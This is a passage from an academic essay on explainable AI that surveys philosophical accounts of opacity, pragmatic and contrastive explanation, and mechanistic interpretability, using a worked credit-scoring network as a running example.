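Scientists used to make this connection first. In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist would help choose the features a program works with, such as the thickness of the cortex, which already meant something to psychiatrists. Networks now often construct their own features. Humphreys came to think that this "representational opacity" pushes scientists out of their own science. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, because scientists still have meaningful control over other important parts of the system. That is a fair point, but such control does not tell a doctor what a particular network is responding to.

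Anders Søgaard, whose definition of training opacity Stein and Raidl quote, divides opacity differently, into two kinds. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights came from the training data. To find what causes opacity, Søgaard imagines taking a simple, readable model and adding one suspect feature at a time.

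He concludes that size is enough to produce inference opacity. No reader could follow a list of a million if-then rules, however clear each rule was. Non-linear functions and hidden units without assigned meanings are not enough, since the credit scorer has both and is still easy to follow. If Søgaard is right, large networks are not uniquely mysterious, and a much smaller model that behaves in nearly the same way would help most. But substitutes tend to become less faithful as they get smaller.

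He attributes training opacity to learning in small steps whose order matters. For example, suppose the scorer trains on two past customers. The first, (4, 3, 1), repaid and has a target score of 2. The second, (5, 3, 1), did not repay and has a target score of 0. As before, only the output weights change, starting from 1 and -1, and the learning rate is 0.05.

| Order of training | Weight on h1 | Weight on h2 | Score of a new applicant, (4, 2, 1) | Decision |
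|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, then defaulted | 0.88 | -0.96 | 1.76 | Refuse |
| Defaulted, then repaid | 1.03 | -0.87 | 2.06 | Lend |

The machine was trained on the same two customers both times, but the new applicant's loan depends on which of them came first. Anyone with a record of the order can check this by hand, but someone with only the final weights and several thousand unordered customer files cannot. Part of the remedy, then, is to keep the record. Stein and Raidl are more worried about what a complete record leaves unexplained.

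### Stein and Raidl on opacity in training

Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, the kind of mathematical model scientists use for weather or animal populations. The weights at any moment are the system's state, the learning algorithm is the law by which the state changes, and the training data are the environment. Stein and Raidl then ask whether training shares three features that make complex systems in nature hard to understand.

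One feature is sensitivity to the starting point. A standard illustration is the rule that replaces a number x with 4x(1 - x). Ten rounds of this turn 0.51 into about 0.53, but 0.52 into about 0.996. Such sensitivity is a serious problem in nature because nobody can measure the starting point exactly. Researchers who train a network know its starting weights exactly, and Stein and Raidl say that the particular values matter less than the method of drawing them. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task when its starting weights were drawn from one bell curve, but failed to learn it at all when they were drawn from another that differed in a single parameter.

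On this account, researchers lack pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to tell roughly what will happen without doing the whole calculation and to bring about the result they want. They have few principled guidelines for choosing starting weights, for example, and often guess.

But the same research also provides part of an explanation. Some units get stuck in a region where their output hardly responds to changes in their input. The size of each adjustment depends on that response, so their weights hardly move. In an extreme case, the weights don't move at all. If the weight on income in the scorer's h1 had started at -1 instead of 1, h1 would be max(0, -x1 - x2), which is always 0 because incomes and debts are never negative. A small change in h1's weights would not affect the score, so the slope for each of them would be 0, and h1 would stay at 0 however many customers the engineers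 added. Someone who knows this can predict the failure without running anything, and can avoid it, so opacity can be reduced at least in this respect.

The second feature is feedback. In a population of foxes and rabbits, each hunt changes the number of rabbits, which changes the chances of the next hunt. During training, a network's weights affect one another's adjustments in much the same way. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have struggled to find a manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop, and so have to rely on experiments.

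Researchers often design their experiments in ways that favour the result they hope for, concentrate on performance, leave important concepts vague, and use statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Some published results have failed to replicate. These problems hinder understanding, but most of them are faults in how people do research. Better experiments would reduce them without changing the feedback.

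The third feature is sensitivity to the data and their order. In an early experiment by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a network learned to classify shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it did on new images depended on when the switch happened. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. After training with the altered image, the network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images.

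Stein and Raidl take this to show that researchers sometimes cannot recognise important consequences of the data by looking at them. That is true, and rather alarming. But Koh and Liang chose how to alter the image by calculating which change would have the largest effect, so calculation could identify a consequence that researchers would have missed by looking.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of training, not from a lack of access or the limits of human minds. Removing the three features would fundamentally change how these machines learn, so some opacity may be irreducible, and attempts to reduce it in any way other than building interpretable machines from the start "might be a pipe dream".

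The argument justifies the "may" but not much more. Even if the sensitivity is permanent, the lack of understanding need not be. The weather is extremely sensitive to small disturbances, and meteorologists can still explain a storm once it has happened. Sensitivity mainly limits forecasting. It is also odd to say that human limits play no part when the understanding in question is what a researcher can anticipate without calculating, since a researcher with a quicker mind would anticipate more. Stein and Raidl end by suggesting that scientists look for a coarser level of description, as they do with other complex systems, which would be pointless if nothing could be done about the opacity.

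### Could a complete explanation be impossible?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) makes the much bolder claim that an advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both "100% accurate and comprehensible". He exempts simple machines in restricted domains, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. His main concern is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

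Yampolskiy gives the example of a network that decides on a mortgage application by looking at 100 facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and all the weights is useless. One that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, he says, because the other 98 contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different.

The last step is mistaken, or at least needs more support. When the scorer refuses (4, 3, 1) under its original weights, the bank could say, "Your income exceeds your debts by only $10,000, and we refuse everyone for whom the figure is below $20,000." This leaves out the applicant's years at the address and h2, which did lower the score, but it is true and enough to guarantee the refusal. An explanation can omit contributing factors without being inaccurate, provided it doesn't claim to be a complete account of the score.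 There may be no such short statement for a given decision by a large network, but we can't tell that from the number of its inputs.

Yampolskiy also has a mathematical argument. He compares explaining a model to compressing a file without loss, because an explanation must be simpler than the whole model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N - 1 shorter ones, counting the empty string. With three digits, there are eight strings and seven shorter ones. So no method can shorten every string and still let us recover the original.

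The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that some strings cannot be compressed, not that an AI's decisions are among them. English text compresses well because it is full of regularities, and a learning machine that succeeds on new cases has presumably picked up some regularities too. Besides, the information relevant to one decision may be a small part of the model. Yampolskiy replies that an AI could make only decisions it can explain, but that these would not be the best ones. This assumes that the best decisions cannot be explained, which is part of what he needs to prove.

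He also claims that people could not fully understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He supports this well by pointing out that any neural network can in principle be converted into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. He also suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 is out of reach because nobody has ever scored so high. This argument is much weaker, because IQ scores rank people against each other and do not measure the difficulty of ideas. People also understand things in groups, over many years and with the help of notation.

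Another problem is that Yampolskiy counts a justification of a decision as an explanation of it. He says that a chess program might explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That proves the move was good but doesn't tell us how the program found it, and a strong player could work out the checkmate without looking inside the program. So a machine's decision might be easy to justify even if its workings are impossible to follow.

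It is hard to deny the more modest claim that, for a large enough machine, any complete account of the computation is too long for a person to take in. Whether this prevents explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be complete, or on which elements are, in Humphreys's phrase, "epistemically relevant". Yampolskiy allows that an explanation's usefulness depends on who is trying to understand it, and notes that a five-year-old who asks where babies come from gets an answer that doesn't mention DNA.

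### Is inscrutability an excuse?

Some critics think that talk of opacity excuses the makers of these machines too easily. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, calls such talk a category error. People build a system for a purpose, choose its design and decide that it is good enough to use. It can therefore be understood through its goals, design, inputs, outputs and results. If its controllers cannot say why it works, they have chosen to use something they did not examine properly, and Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice".

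One of Kroll's examples is online advertising, where it is hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement. Companies still invest heavily in these systems because they are profitable. Kroll regards the missing explanation as a design choice. He makes a similar point about credit. A machine might learn that well-dressed borrowers are good risks, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a proper review would reject the model without tracing its calculations. He says that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". The law holds doctors to a standard of care even though they cannot foresee every outcome either.

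*Seeing without knowing*, an article on the limits of transparency, gives another reason to doubt the opacity view. It questions whether opening a black box would ever be enough to know how a system works and govern it, although people sometimes assume that seeing the system is sufficient.

Kroll is right about responsibility, but his argument changes the thing to be explained. A bank's purpose in building a credit scorer explains why the bank has one, but not why the scorer refused this applicant or why it treats recent movers as it does. Knowing a system's purpose also doesn't guarantee knowing its weaknesses. Samuel knew what his checkers program was for and had designed its scoring tables himself, yet he still learned from his opponents where it played badly. Kroll concedes that learning technologies are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism. He calls the barrier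 "illusory" because the controllers could have chosen differently, but the technologies they did choose are still difficult to understand.

One can accept that the opacity is real without accepting it as an excuse. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose image recogniser flags an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons no user could have predicted. If an officer has to look at the video before anyone acts, the mistake does no further harm. If the same recogniser controls an autonomous weapon, the person may be dead before anyone looks. Nobody may be able to explain the recogniser's mistake in either case. But whoever connected it to the weapon knew that it could make mistakes nobody would foresee, and can be asked to explain the decision to connect it.

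## The view that an explanation answers someone's question

An engineer can explain the credit scorer badly even when it is perfectly transparent to them. Suppose the refused applicant, (4, 3, 1), asks why, and the engineer reads out all eight weights. The reply is true and leaves nothing out, but it tells the applicant nothing they wanted to know because it doesn't answer their question.

This suggests that explanation is a relation among a fact, a question about that fact and a person who wants the answer. A statement about a machine is true or false whoever hears it, but on this view it explains something only when it answers a question. Explanations outside computing seem to work the same way. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) consider why a cheetah can reach 120 kilometres an hour. A physiologist would describe its muscles and metabolism, an ecologist the fast prey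 it has to catch, and an evolutionary biologist the series of species it evolved from. All three explanations are valid, and it makes little sense to ask which is best without saying who wants to know and what for.

### What a why-question contains

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of explanation*, gave the idea its best-known form. He wrote that "an explanation is an answer to a why-question", and that a theory of explanation must therefore be a theory of why-questions. He divided such a question into a topic, which is the fact the person asks about; a contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives the person has in mind; and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer.

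A question arises only if its topic is true, the alternatives are false and it has a true and relevant answer. Otherwise the proper response is to reject the question. For example, if an applicant asks why the scorer marked them down for renting by the week, the question does not arise, because rental terms are not among the scorer's inputs.

People often leave the contrast unspoken. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* gives the example of asking why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" might explain why he ate the apple rather than leaving it on the tree, but not why he ate an apple rather than a pear.

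Van Fraassen used contrasts to analyse explanations of paresis, a disease that only about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop. Untreated syphilis is a good answer if we ask why a town's mayor has paresis when the other townspeople do not, but it is not an answer if we ask why the mayor has it when other syphilitic members of the same club do not. Hempel's refusal to count the infection as an explanation was therefore right only for the second question.

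Even when the topic and the contrast stay the same, the answer to a question depends on the relevance relation. Someone who asks why blood circulates can be told that the heart pumps it or that the tissues need oxygen. Similarly, a loan applicant who asks why the bank refused may want to know what in the figures led to the refusal, or why a bank is justified in treating such figures as a bad sign.

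Van Fraassen thought that a shadow could help to explain the height of the thing that casts it, which the flagpole example seemed to rule out. In his story, a traveller hears that the owner of a tower chose its height so that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love to a woman he later killed. A critic can reply that the owner's wish for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. But the story shows that people can reasonably want different kinds of answer about the same tower. In this theory, context therefore affects both which question arises and how people evaluate the answers, as Cani (2016) notes in *The Pragmatics of explanation*.

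### Two questions about one refusal

Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did the bank refuse me rather than accept me?" A correct answer is that the bank refuses anyone whose income exceeds their debts by less than $20,000, and the applicant's does so by only $10,000. Citing their debts alone does not answer the question, because someone with the same debts and the same single year at their address would get the loan with an income of $60,000.

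Suppose the applicant finds out that a neighbour, (4, 1, 1), scored 3 and got a loan, and asks, "Why did the bank refuse me when it accepted my neighbour?" The two have the same income and moved in at the same time, but the neighbour owes $10,000 and the applicant owes $30,000. Debt alone answers this question, because the extra $20,000 lowers h1 from 3 to 1 and raises h2 from 0 to 1, which accounts for the whole three-point gap. If the applicant had asked about a cousin with the figures (6, 3, 1), who scores 2, the answer would have been income alone, even though the refusal, the machine and the person asking are the same.

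According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), the philosopher David Lewis thought that a contrastive question asks what distinguishes the actual causal history from the alternative one. The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into the Difference Condition, which requires an answer to cite a causal difference between the two cases. Not every difference answers the question. If the neighbour had lived at their address for five years, for example, the answer would still be debt, because the same length of time would have raised the applicant's score only to 1.

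Lipton also noticed that contrastive questions can be easier to answer than plain ones. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, take up his point that a complete answer does not require knowing all the causes of the event. A clerk who has never seen the scorer's formulas could answer the question about the neighbour. The scorer always gives the same output for the same inputs, so if debt is the only input that differs, debt must account for the difference. The same reasoning works for a network with a trillion weights. But most pairs of applicants differ in several respects, and then the clerk would have to find out which of them mattered.

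Some philosophers doubt that contrasts need a special theory. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question, properly understood, are equivalent. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that David-Hillel Ruben thinks traditional theories can handle contrasts. Hempel could treat the applicant's question as a request to deduce both decisions. Both deductions would mention the shared income, the year at the address and all the weights, and the applicant would have to compare them to find that the difference is the debt. That may be good enough for Ruben, but it leaves the applicant to pick out the relevant fact, which is much of what people want an explainer to do.

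### Explaining as something people do

Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory includes the audience in the definition of explaining. To explain something is to say something with the intention of making it understandable, by getting the audience to know that one's words correctly answer the question. Philosophers of language call this an illocutionary act, meaning an act performed in speaking, such as promising or warning. A teacher can perform it even if the class doesn't understand. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein warned that critics and defenders of the standard models may mean different things when they call explanation "pragmatic".

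Some software uses his theory. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that the more questions an explanatory tool can answer, including unstated ones, the more usable its explanations will be. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) describes an extension of this kind that adds interactive explanations to the static one in an IBM credit-approval system. This suits the loan applicant, who may not think to ask about the neighbour until they hear why they missed the threshold.

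The best-known evidence about what recipients expect comes from the computer scientist Tim Miller. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and reported several findings that he thought most people in artificial intelligence didn't know. People ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and select one or two causes in a biased way. Explanations are also social, because the person explaining adapts them to what they think the other person already believes. Citing a probability is less effective than citing a cause, so telling the applicant that people with similar figures often default would be unsatisfying unless the bank also explained why they do.

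Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, used these findings in a program that schedules hospital nurses. If someone asks why Zelda is working the day shift, the program works out what would have happened otherwise and checks that alternative for a broken rule. Zelda prefers days, and ignoring a preference adds 3 penalty points. Leaving a shift short adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds 7. The program can then cite whatever the actual schedule avoided. Explaining this program is easier than explaining a learning machine because people wrote down the penalties and know what each one is for.

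Miller's findings describe the explanations people ask for and accept, which are not necessarily the ones they should get. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposes understanding as the goal by which to judge explanations. Philosophers have traditionally required explanations to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque network's decisions. Understanding can come from models that are not strictly true. A map of an underground railway distorts distances and tunnel positions, yet passengers understand the railway better with it than with an exact survey. An engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newton's physics, which is strictly false. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for such models, and Will Fleisher has since defended explanation methods as idealisations of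 this sort.

Páez thinks a simplified model of a network should match the network as closely as possible, and that its users should know where it fails. He does not let the recipient decide what is true enough, and he criticises van Fraassen's and Achinstein's theories for lacking objectivity. His claim that true explanations are out of reach seems too strong, though, because the clerk's answer about debt is true.

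Páez also distinguishes two kinds of statement that people often confuse. "Your debts were $20,000 higher than your neighbour's" states a fact that answers a question about why one thing happened rather than another. "If your debts had been $20,000, you would have got the loan" describes a change that would have led to a different result. Páez counts this as a hypothetical statement, not an explanation.

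### Which people ask which questions

Zednik developed the most detailed scheme for matching explanations to recipients. He took the recipients from a list by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who distinguished six roles around a learning machine, and the questions from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr thought that explaining any system that processes information, from human vision to a supermarket cash register, requires answering questions at three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes to get from input to output. The implementational level covers where in the hardware those steps take place.

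In this scheme, an answer to a "why" question connects the machine's behaviour with some regularity in the world, so finding it means looking at the machine's surroundings as well as inside it. Zednik illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Its users knew what it did (sort the pictures correctly) but were badly wrong about why.

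The table applies the scheme to a bank's loan system.

| Role | In the bank | Main question | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data | What? | Dates of birth go in as year, month, day |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides | Why? | An output of 0.794 means a high risk |
| Decision-subject | Loan applicant | Why? | A low income contributed to the refusal |
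| Data-subject | Past customer in the training data | Why? | Which personal facts the system represents |
| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Why? | Whether it links foreign birth with risk |
| Creator | Software or hardware engineer | How and where? | Which categories it has learned, and which parts do the work |

Zednik thinks that engineers rarely gain much from knowing the value of a single weight, because they often cannot tell in advance whether changing it will transform the machine's behaviour or make no visible difference. They need a more abstract explanation, such as the method a network uses to do arithmetic. For example, Hupkes and colleagues trained networks to evaluate expressions such as (5-((2-3)+7)), reading from left to right. After reading the 3, a network that worked out each bracket separately should hold the value -1, while one that kept a running total, changing signs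 as it went, should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read such values from the first one's hidden units, and the results fitted the running total better.

The roles are not rigid. Zednik notes that an applicant may ask a where-question, because the country in which a company stores data affects which laws protect it. He generally steers applicants away from how-questions because the data structures and processes belong to the company, but this is a weak reason. Ownership may give the company a reason to keep them secret, but it has no bearing on whether they would explain the refusal. The courts decide what the law entitles an applicant to know.

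Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, finds more generally that knowing someone's role is not enough to choose an explanation, because one person can have several questions. An applicant who is curious about machine learning may ask both why the bank refused the loan and how the system works inside. In Buchholz's own example of a false belief, Anne thinks a bank refused her loan because her salary is too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. She needs to know what went into the machine, which in Zednik's scheme is mainly an operator's concern.

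Buchholz therefore asks what needs explaining, to whom, for what goal, and by what method. Explaining a given topic to a given person is an end, and we should adopt a method if and only if it furthers that end. If the explanation is itself a means to a further goal, we should start from that goal and work backwards. Buchholz complains that European rules on transparency do not state their ends precisely enough for anyone to do this.

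The choice of method can depend on the further goal. "If your debts had been $20,000, you would have got the loan" may help an applicant contest a refusal. But it can fail as advice, because it ignores how changing one thing affects others. If the applicant sells a work van to pay off $10,000 and then earns $10,000 a year less, the new figures are (3, 2, 1), the score is 1, and the bank refuses again.

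This account is more useful for choosing tools than for defining what an explanation is. Buchholz deliberately uses the word "explanation" for whatever an explanation method produces, whether or not it meets any philosopher's definition. Explanations then have to be judged by the ends they are meant to serve, and nothing in the account guarantees that people will choose good ends.

### Purposes instead of preferences

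Nyrup and Robinson try to supply such a standard. They consider an explanation good to the extent that it gives its audience information that enables them, under the right circumstances, to competently draw the inferences needed for the purposes at issue. Those inferences vary with the purpose. For example, if Mo says he understands his fridge, he may mean only that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks and he wishes Jill were there because she understands it, he means that she could repair it.

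A machine's rule can be simple and still explain little. Suppose a system predicts traffic jams at a junction from activity in one group of camera pixels. If the pixels show the turn-off to a road leading to the junction, a traffic engineer can see why the rule works and predict when roadworks will make it fail. If the pixels show a car park across town, the engineer knows what the system responds to but not why that predicts jams. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the engineer has no concept that matches the rule.

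Nyrup and Robinson, unlike Zednik, take the purposes of an explanation from the people discussing whether a system is explainable, who may not be the people receiving the explanation. A regulator can therefore insist that applicants should be able to contest a refusal, even if a particular applicant only wants reassurance. This is an improvement because it brings into the open disagreements about what recipients ought to be able to do, though it doesn't settle them, and Nyrup and Robinson don't claim it does.

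Engineers have begun to write these conditions into formal definitions. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, first define an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. After considering an ambulance driver who needs to know how to cross a busy junction safely, they revise the definition to require that the information be "provably correct" and that its contribution to understanding be measurable.

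### Does a comforting falsehood explain?

If an explanation only had to satisfy the person who receives it, the bank could tell the applicant that it refused them because of their recent move and not because of money. The applicant might be relieved and stop asking. But the account would be false, because the bank would refuse anyone with the same finances, however long they had lived there. It would be very strange to say that the applicant had been given an explanation.

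Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a version of this objection to van Fraassen. They argued that if any relation can serve as the relevance relation, then anything can explain anything. Someone could ask why John F. Kennedy died on the day he did, choose astral influence as the relevance relation, and receive the positions of the planets as an answer. The planets may really have been in those positions, so requiring answers to be true does not rule this one out.

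Nyrup and Robinson largely accept this consequence. They imagine a system that predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma. The patient's relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation only has to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true. Nyrup and Robinson say that an astrological account would be a good explanation in that context. They add that such contexts are rare, since people usually want their story to be accurate as well. Their objection to giving relatives nothing but a coherent story is ethical, because doing so may be paternalistic or manipulative.

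It is hard to see why the relatives' story should count as an explanation. It may console them, but it gives them no insight into why the system made its prediction and would not improve their inferences about the system. Nyrup may have moved some way towards this view. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, a paper with five co-authors, makes the quality of an explanation depend on faithfulness as well as on people's goals and contexts (summarised in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, 2026).

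Others would give up truth only for some purposes. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, suggest that when a service robot surprises someone, a plausible account that the person is likely to accept may be better than the true one. For investigating accidents or checking that a system obeys the law, they require the true reason. They also point out that users may be unable to tell which kind of account they have received. An applicant who planned an appeal based on a merely plausible account would be in a bad position.

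The most direct remedy is to require truth, but a true statement can still mislead. Achinstein's definition already refers to a correct answer, and Merhout and Inclezan adopt the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say only what they believe to be true. Yet the bank could tell the applicant, "You have been at your address for only a year", which is true and did lower the score. The applicant would naturally conclude that waiting will help, but it won't. It must also be true that the cited fact made the difference between refusal and acceptance.

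Leue and colleagues ask for proof, which is more than they need. An explanation can be correct even if nobody can prove it, and for a large network there may be no simpler model from which to deduce an explanation. They also concede that an explanation need not be correct, but they include correctness in their definition because explanations based on false information are undesirable. That is a good reason to require correctness in an engineering standard, but a poor reason to make it part of the definition.

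Another remedy is to require that the explanation help someone succeed at a task. The story about the recent move fails this test if the applicant's task is to get a loan, because waiting will not produce one. But some false explanations pass. Suppose the bank says that it never lends to people with debts above $20,000. The applicant pays off $10,000, keeps the same income, and gets the loan with a score of 2. The rule is still false, because the bank would lend to the applicant's sister, whose figures are (7, 5, 3) and whose score is also 2. If the applicant tells her the rule, she may never apply. Success at one task is therefore weaker evidence that an explanation is true than it seems, but it is hard to succeed at a wide range of tasks with a false one.

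Both remedies bring back a standard that does not depend on the recipient. Whether debt made the difference is a fact about the scorer, and whether the applicant gets the loan next time does not depend on how convincing they found the explanation. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) sensibly separate how much someone needs to grasp, which varies with who they are, what they want to understand and why, from what is true, which their wishes do not affect. Giving someone an account does not guarantee that they will make sense of it (Zhong, 2026, *GFGE*), and only experiments can settle whether they do.

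Kitcher and Salmon thought that van Fraassen could not accept such a standard, because he held that a theory needs no objective merit beyond fitting what we can observe. People who explain learning machines can accept it more easily, because they can test relevance by changing the applicant's debt, running the scorer again and seeing whether the decision changes.

The recipient still matters, even though the machine determines what depends on what. A critic may say that the explanation is already there and the person asking merely chooses which part of it to hear. That is a fair description of the neighbour and the cousin, since the scorer's formulas contain both answers. But the formulas do not single out debt or income as the reason for the refusal, so someone who knew them by heart would still have to ask the applicant who the comparison was with.

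## The view that the mechanism explains, whoever asks

The applicant got different answers about the neighbour and the cousin because those were different questions. But the same eight weights made both answers true, and would have done so even if the applicant had never asked. Some philosophers conclude that a machine's behaviour is explained by the parts and steps that produced it, whether or not anyone understands them.

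Medicine offers some support for this view. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 that it stops the body from making substances called prostaglandins. It seems natural to say that Vane found the explanation and that it had been correct all along, whatever questions people were asking in 1930.

The view also rules out comforting falsehoods as explanations, because an applicant's relief has no bearing on how the scorer computes. And when an engineer simplifies an explanation for an applicant who couldn't follow it, the first version must already have been an explanation.

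### Does complexity take explanations away?

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) defends a version of this view for neural networks. It argues that adding complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable. Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table because somebody put a magnet near it, and we deduce its movement from the law that magnets attract ferrous metals. We could replace that law with many laws about magnetic force, friction and motion that together entail it. The deduction would be harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction from laws and facts, so by Hempel's standard it would still explain the movement.

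They make the same point about three other accounts of explanation. Hempel's statistical account allows laws that make an event probable instead of certain. Salmon's causal account traces physical processes and the places where they interact, as when two sound waves cancel each other out. The "new mechanist" accounts describe a mechanism, which can have a million parts, as entities and activities that regularly bring a phenomenon about, the way biologists describe ribosomes and other molecules making a protein.

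The main example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% in a hospital. A deductive explanation of one classification would list every weight, the network's structure and the image's pixel values, and then derive the output. The statistical version explains the network's accuracy by citing its training procedure and data. The causal version follows signals from unit to unit, and the mechanist version describes units and layers as the mechanism's entities and signalling as its activity.

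If this is right, the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really a trade-off between accuracy and understanding. Most recent philosophers of understanding think that understanding requires an explanation and something more, such as a mental grasp of it. This allows for explanations that nobody grasps. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into a more understandable one.

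Erasmus and colleagues do not adopt a stronger position, set out by the philosopher Carl Craver, that explanations are the physical mechanisms themselves and cannot be good or bad: "They just are." On that position, every network has an explanation simply because it exists. Erasmus and colleagues recognise that this would not help anyone who asks for explainable AI, so they count as explanations only accounts that somebody can state and that match the world.

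### Páez's reply

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that their thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if the thesis means that people can always give a true description of what produced the output.

One of his objections is that a list of one network's weights is a very long conjunction of particular facts, not a law in Hempel's sense. That seems correct, but someone who thinks mechanisms explain behaviour does not need Hempel's laws.

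Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different settings produce equivalent models. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If we swapped the credit scorer's two hidden units, along with their output weights, every applicant would get the same score. An outsider who saw only the scores couldn't tell the two versions apart, but the bank could by reading the weights in the model file.

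His argument about the statistical account is stronger. If a program recognises cats reliably, we can expect it to be right about the next cat, but we can't tell from its reliability how it reached that answer. Erasmus and colleagues avoid this difficulty only by explaining the network's overall accuracy instead of a single output, and Páez points out that these are different things to explain.

Páez objects to the two causal accounts on the grounds that a network is a mathematical function, and that talk of units sending signals is only an analogy. He says the real causes are in the hardware, and a computer may use different physical components each time it runs the same program. This is the most interesting objection, but it proves less than he wants. In the sense of causation that the philosopher James Woodward made popular, causes are things we could change to get a different result.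 The numbers stored in a running network fit that description, because an engineer who changes one of them can change the output. Páez himself thinks Woodward's theory would have suited machine learning better than the accounts Erasmus and colleagues chose.

The remaining dispute is mostly about the level of explanation. Páez says the connection between a network's inputs and its output is too tangled to make sense of, even when all the weights are known. Erasmus and colleagues would call that a failure of understanding, and they allow that there may be higher-level mechanisms that are easier to follow. Biologists, for example, explain how a cell makes protein by describing its ribosomes, not by listing its atoms. Whether large networks have comparable mechanisms is an empirical question, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability have been trying to answer.

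### A small network taken apart

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The methods resemble biology more than programming, and *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* compares them to the strategies life scientists use to discover how a system is organised. Unlike biologists, researchers can measure every number in a network exactly and repeat any experiment.

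The aim looked realistic for very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one that had learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, in this case 113. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network placed numbers around circles and added them as angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

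```
cos(x + y) = cos x * cos y - sin x * sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x * cos y + cos x * sin y
```

On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The cosine and sine of 270 degrees are 0 and -1, and those of 150 degrees are -0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (-0.87) - (-1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (-1) × (-0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

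The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its distance from this angle. On the clock, 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 both score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998. The network widens this gap by using a handful of circles with different spacings. On a second clock face with successive hours 150 degrees apart, for example, 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score -0.87. Adding the two faces gives 2 a total of 2, its neighbours 0, and the best of the other answers 1.

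Nobody had programmed the network to do trigonometry, so the researchers tested whether this description matched what the network was actually computing. Deleting the activity that matched the circles ruined the network's answers, while deleting the rest made them no worse. This is about as close to a complete explanation as anyone could reasonably ask for, though the network does only one kind of sum.

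### Tracing the steps of a language model

Language models are much harder to explain, partly because a single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to get around this by studying a substitute for the network that is easier to interpret.

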